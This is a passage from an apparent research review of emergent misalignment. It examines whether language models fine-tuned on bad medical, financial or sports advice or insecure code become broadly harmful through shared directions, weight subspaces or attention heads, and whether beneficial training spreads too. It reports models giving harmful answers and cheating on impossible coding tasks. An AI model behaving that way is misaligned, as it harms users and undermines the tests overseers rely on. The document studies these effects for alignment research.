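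They then removed directions from the model trained on medical advice. Removing its own direction cut misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised misalignment to 15.28%, though it should have fallen if the two models shared a common variable. Without a random direction for comparison, it is unclear how much of the rise came from disturbing the model in general. The experiment also leaves open whether separately trained models change their weights in similar ways.

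### The cost of a narrow solution

A model could in principle learn to give bad financial advice without becoming misaligned more broadly. According to Zhang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) that this narrow solution is much harder to reach than the general one, by measures of efficiency and stability.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Let the activations for a finance question be c + d, where c is common to all questions and d is specific to finance. The two are perpendicular and have length one. Training has to find a vector w whose dot product with c + d, the push towards a harmful answer, equals 1. The shortest such vector is

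w = ½(c + d)

and its length is 0.71. For a medical question c + e, with e perpendicular to both c and d, the push is ½, so half of the effect spreads. A narrow solution can't use c, which leaves w = d, with a length of 1. The narrow solution needs a change 41% larger, so training that favours small changes will find the general one. The calculation also reproduces Li and colleagues' gradient, because questions that share more with the training questions receive a larger push.

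Here, the general solution is easier because the questions have something in common. The calculation assumes that the same push produces harmful answers about both finance and medicine. Either a shared disposition or a shared output route would satisfy this assumption. An easy general solution is therefore evidence against completely separate mechanisms, but it doesn't show which kind of sharing the model has.

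Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, looking for runs that learned the advice at least as well as another run but were better aligned on other subjects. The largest difference in alignment they found was small, and it shrank as they added evaluation questions. This is weak evidence that learning the advice without side effects takes a larger change to the weights, because none of the schedules penalised side effects. A direct test would train one model on the bad advice alone and another on the same advice with a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects, then compare the sizes of their weight changes once both had learned the advice equally well.

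### Training on good behaviour

If bad behaviour spreads because training moves a shared variable, good behaviour should spread as well. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in 2026, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data with conversations they had written to reward 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, across 12 domains. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations than a model trained for equally long on the usual data, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It was statistically significantly better on 30 evaluations and significantly worse on three.

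In a narrower version, all the added conversations were about health. The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, including ones for deception and cheating. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score on a general test of misalignment rose from 0.840 to 0.877, but this change was not significant.

Jagadeesh and colleagues checked several other explanations. Rewarding the beneficial traits improved scores on seven of ten evaluations, while rewarding general helpfulness on the same conversations improved none significantly. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations, which could raise many scores at once. But among answers where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. It also improved on 14 of 16 evaluations based on real use, so recognising artificial tests can't explain all of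 the improvement. The average gain on those evaluations was only 3.6 points.

Improved general ability is harder to rule out as an explanation. The model's score rose from 23.4% to 30.5% on a test of software engineering, and from 71.5% to 76.2% on graduate-level science questions. Jagadeesh and colleagues report these gains as evidence that the training did no harm. But the model may have learned to work more carefully, which would improve many alignment scores even without a variable for beneficial behaviour. And although the health conversations covered one subject, the training rewarded broad traits such as honesty. The results are therefore better evidence that a trait carries over to new subjects than that different traits share a variable.

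In a last experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues took the model that had received beneficial training and fine-tuned it on bad medical advice. Its score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, fell by 0.31, compared with 0.35 for a comparison model. But its score on the general misalignment test fell by only 0.08, compared with 0.36. Both models had learned to give bad medical advice to a similar degree, but the misalignment spread much further in the comparison model. That model had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so any long period of such training might have limited the spread.

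## Whether separately fine-tuned models changed the same parts

Models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice all become broadly harmful. They behave alike, but training may have changed different parts of each model. If it changed the same part in all of them, the original model probably had a single variable that all three datasets strengthened.

Researchers have compared separately fine-tuned models by their weights, activations and components. Two models agree in weights if training altered the same parameters in the same way, in activations if their internal states moved in the same direction, and in components if the same parts of the network, such as particular attention heads, produce the change. None of these implies the others. Different weight changes can move activations in the same direction, and the same head can matter in both models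 while passing on different information. The most direct test of function is to move a part from one model into another and see whether it has the same effect there.

### Weight changes and shared subspaces

*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, compares the weight changes in models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets. The changes had relatively high cosine similarities and occupied overlapping low-dimensional subspaces. The paper concludes that training on different narrow tasks leads to the same set of parameter directions.

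But fine-tuned models often share subspaces even when their tasks have little in common. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) examined over 1,200 networks, including 500 versions of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on diverse tasks. Within each architecture, a few directions captured most of the variation in the weights.

A large general effect of fine-tuning can make unrelated changes look similar. Suppose training on any set of short answers changes the weights by u, which has length 2, and each harmful dataset adds its own change of length 1, perpendicular to u and to the changes added by the other harmful datasets. The cosine between two models' total changes is then 4/5, or 0.8, although the harmful parts have nothing in common. Subtracting the average change across several harmless fine-tunes from each model's total change would remove most of u.

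Separately fine-tuned models can also agree because they started from the same random values. Many of these models come from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and adds an update BA, the product of two thin matrices. A usually starts with random values and B starts at zero. Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, found that A matrices from different tasks were very similar when the runs used the same random seed. With different seeds, the A matrices had little similarity even for the same task, while the B matrices stayed more alike.

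In the simplest case, A is a single row a, which determines the inputs that the update responds to, and B is a single column b, which determines what it writes. The cosine between two updates is then

cos(b_1, b_2) × cos(a_1, a_2)

If two runs start with the same rows in A and hardly change them, their updates respond to the same inputs whatever the models learned. If the rows are unrelated between runs, the cosine similarity between the updates is near zero even when both write the same vector. Comparing A and B separately, over several seeds, avoids both problems.

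### What interpolation proves

The workshop experiments also mixed the weights of two harmful models:

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

The mixtures stayed coherent and broadly misaligned. A second version of the workshop paper reports that the models' features mixed linearly too.

Averaging the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model's weights) often produces a model whose features are close to the average of theirs. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, found this at each layer of image and text models fine-tuned on different tasks, such as recognising digits rotated by different angles.

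If features mix linearly, interpolating between two harmful models can produce another harmful model even when training changed different variables in each. Suppose medical training raises f by 1, sports training raises g by 1, and misalignment depends on f + g. Halfway between the models, f and g are each ½, so their sum is still 1. The midpoint may therefore be harmful only because both variables affect the same output.

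High loss on the straight line between the fine-tuned models' weights would have been more informative than low loss. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied copies of the language model BERT that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, some copies relied on word overlap and others took account of syntax. The loss rose on the straight line between copies from different groups but stayed low between copies from the same group. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) conjectures that two models use different mechanisms if no straight path of low loss connects them. This conjecture doesn't imply that models with such a path use the same mechanism.

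Adding the weight changes instead of averaging them gave an inconclusive result. Changes to separate variables should accumulate when added, but when *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* added the updates from four single-subject fine-tunes, the log-probability of misaligned answers rose less than it had in three of the four separate models. All four may have already pushed one variable to its limit, or the updates may have interfered with each other. The measure is also a poor guide to misalignment, because training on harmless data from four subjects raised it by 115.2 natural-log units, almost as much as the merger did (115.6).

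### Attention heads that recur in three models

Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head adds its own vector to the residual stream. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for heads that carry misalignment in three LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on medical, financial and sports advice. They used 69 prompts, each with an aligned and a misaligned response, and kept nine prompts for the final tests.

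For each fine-tuned model, the researchers computed the difference-in-means direction between misaligned and aligned responses at layer 23. They then put one attention head's output from the fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this turned the activations towards that direction. They repeated this for all 368 heads in earlier layers and ranked the heads for each model by the size of the effect. Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were in the top five for all three models.

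If the rankings were random, the expected number of heads in all three lists would be 368 × (5/368)³, or about 0.001. Chance is a weak baseline, though, because some heads may respond strongly to any training on advice. Haseeb and Tahir also fine-tuned a model on good medical advice, and replacing the medical model's five heads in that model hardly changed its preferences between responses. They don't report the good-advice model's own ranking, which would show whether the same three heads also rank highest after harmless training.

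Next, they had each model write 144 responses to the nine prompts while replacing the outputs of its top five heads with the original model's outputs. The table gives the share of misaligned responses.

| Model | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

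The random figures are averages over ten sets of heads from the same layers, and in all three models the top five heads gave a larger reduction than every one of those sets. Coherence did not fall. The evidence is weakest for the medical model, where the difference from random heads was 10.6 percentage points (95% interval 1.7 to 20.2). Each model's top five also includes two heads that are not common to all three models, so the reductions don't show how much the shared heads contributed.

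The exchange experiment used only the three shared heads. Haseeb and Tahir gave the models fixed responses and measured S, the preference for the misaligned response over the aligned one. The share of the heads' effect that a donor model's heads recovered is

(S_donor − S_original) / (S_own − S_original)

The subscripts show which heads the target model uses: another fine-tuned model's, the original model's or its own. For example, the financial model's score averaged 0.013 with its own heads, −0.107 with the original model's and −0.037 with the medical model's. These averages give a recovery of 0.070/0.120, or 0.58, and averaging the per-prompt ratios gives 0.59. The next table shows all six exchanges, with 95% intervals.

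| Heads from | Into medical model | Into financial model | Into sports model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | – | 0.59 (0.42–0.81) | 0.83 (0.57–1.08) |
| Financial | 1.10 (0.74–1.47) | – | 1.04 (0.76–1.34) |
| Sports | 1.19 (0.78–1.67) | 0.98 (0.79–1.18) | – |

A value of 1 means that the donor's heads had the same effect as the target's own. Only the exchange from medical to financial has an interval that excludes 1. But the test used only nine prompts, and ratios for single prompts ranged from 0.02 to 2.73. On one prompt, the fine-tuned heads made the misaligned response less likely in all three models. That prompt's ratios still count as recovery because they compare the donor's effect with the target's, whether or not that effect is harmful.

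The medical model generated both responses in every pair, which may favour its way of answering. Haseeb and Tahir also computed all three models' directions from the same texts, so differences in wording between the misaligned and aligned texts contribute to all three directions, regardless of what training changed. An exchange with heads from the model trained on good advice would show how much of the recovery is specific to harmful training, but they report none.

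The paper acknowledges that a head's output also depends on earlier layers. The shared heads may pass on a change that training made elsewhere, so the study is stronger evidence that the models use the same components than that training changed the same weights.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

Hunter reached a different conclusion in a 2025 draft on the forum LessWrong, which compared steering vectors from six misaligned fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One research group had trained three of the models, on medical, financial and sports advice, and another researcher had trained a second medical model. Hunter had trained the other two, one on helpful answers full of profanity and one on malicious answers.

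The vectors formed three groups. The two medical vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.85, the financial and sports vectors 0.75, and the profanity and malicious vectors 0.41. Similarities between groups were near zero or negative. For example, the average medical vector had a cosine similarity of −0.18 (an angle of 100.2°) with the average of the profanity and malicious vectors. Hunter infers several independent mechanisms with no shared core.

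Hunter's steering vectors were 57–64% effective on the other group's models despite the low cosines, while that group's vectors were only 12–15% effective on Hunter's models. If these percentages were transfer ratios, their product would be at most 0.1, far from the 1 that a single shared variable would give. A shared output route could explain why nearly perpendicular vectors work on the other group's models at all, but not why the effect is so unequal. Hunter suggests that the training procedures differed in how well their vectors transfer, but also says the result might be a measurement artefact.

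### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The three datasets that Haseeb and Tahir used all consist of advice, so they cover different subjects but involve nearly the same task. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) suggests that a well-learned task may rely on computations shared across subjects, so that training on one subject changes how the model does the same task in others. The agreement among the three models may therefore come partly from how Qwen gives advice.

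Li and colleagues, who found almost no similarity between the directions from medical advice and insecure code, also compared formats while keeping the content fixed. In Qwen2.5-32B, format affected the direction more than the harmfulness of the content did. The direction from bad medical advice had a cosine of 0.80 with the direction from training on unpopular tastes in art and music, but only 0.46 with the direction from the same medical advice rewritten as code.

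Format can't explain why Hunter's medical vectors differed from the financial and sports ones, because all of them came from models fine-tuned on advice. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found the medical and financial directions similar. The two analyses used different base models and extracted their directions differently. Hunter took each vector from the layer where it steered best, which varied between models. The same variable can have different directions in different layers, so this choice may explain some of the low cosines. Recomputing all six vectors at one layer and on the same prompts would test this.

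The training method also matters. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code in two ways. LoRA produced 3.4% misaligned answers, and at its smallest size it moved the activations towards a misaligned-persona direction (cosine 0.17). Full fine-tuning on the same data produced 0.3% and moved them away from that direction (−0.10). Hunter's profanity and malicious models differed from the others in both data and training procedure, so the comparison can't separate the effects of each. Vectors from different researchers can still agree, as those from the two medical models did.

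### The common starting model

Haseeb and Tahir started all their fine-tunes from the same weights, and so did Hunter. Agreement among these fine-tunes is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independently trained models would be. According to *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020), models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights have similar features and stay close together in weight space, while models trained from scratch do not.

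Fine-tuning may also do little more than select something the original model already contains. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, split each LoRA update into a part that was the same for every input and a part that varied. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, the constant part alone kept 85% of the improvement on average. This fell to 74% when the model had to learn an arbitrary cipher or lookup table that pretraining couldn't have supplied. If harmful fine-tuning works the same way, several datasets could strengthen one existing feature, and the overlap in the changes they cause would be evidence about that checkpoint. But the changes could also overlap because almost any fine-tuning of that checkpoint uses the same heads and directions. Comparing the harmful fine-tunes with harmless ones, such as models trained on good advice in the same subjects,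 would help to separate these possibilities.

Drake and Eberstadt took a persona direction from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. With the direction added, 2.83% of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. This shows that the direction can increase misalignment without a common post-trained checkpoint, but the experiment did not test models with different pretraining.

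Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, compared four small models from different families, all fine-tuned on the same insecure code. Syed counted how many of 115 answers to questions unrelated to programming contained code or insecure programming patterns. Syed fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's to move directions between models. Subtracting Qwen's mapped direction from Llama reduced the count from 79 to 33, and subtracting Llama's own direction reduced it from 83 to 32. The transfer ratio, which is the first reduction divided by the second, was 0.9.

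However, in all six pairs where a mapped direction worked, at least one random or perpendicular control vector of the same length had at least half as much effect as the mapped direction. The transfer is therefore weak evidence of a common variable. The results aren't strong evidence against one either, because the linear map may have lost the relevant direction and stray code is a poor measure of harmful intent.

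For a stronger comparison, an experimenter could take several separately pretrained models and fine-tune each on harmful and harmless versions of both advice and code, with several seeds for each version. Weights and head numbers don't correspond across architectures, so the experimenter would compare the relations between tasks instead. For each task, they could subtract the change produced by harmless fine-tuning from the change produced by harmful fine-tuning. They could then compute the cosines and transfer ratios between tasks within each base model and check whether the same pattern appears in every model family. To test whether a harmful direction from one model works in another, they could fit a map between the two models on neutral text and check that the mapped direction works better than directions mapped from harmless fine-tunes.
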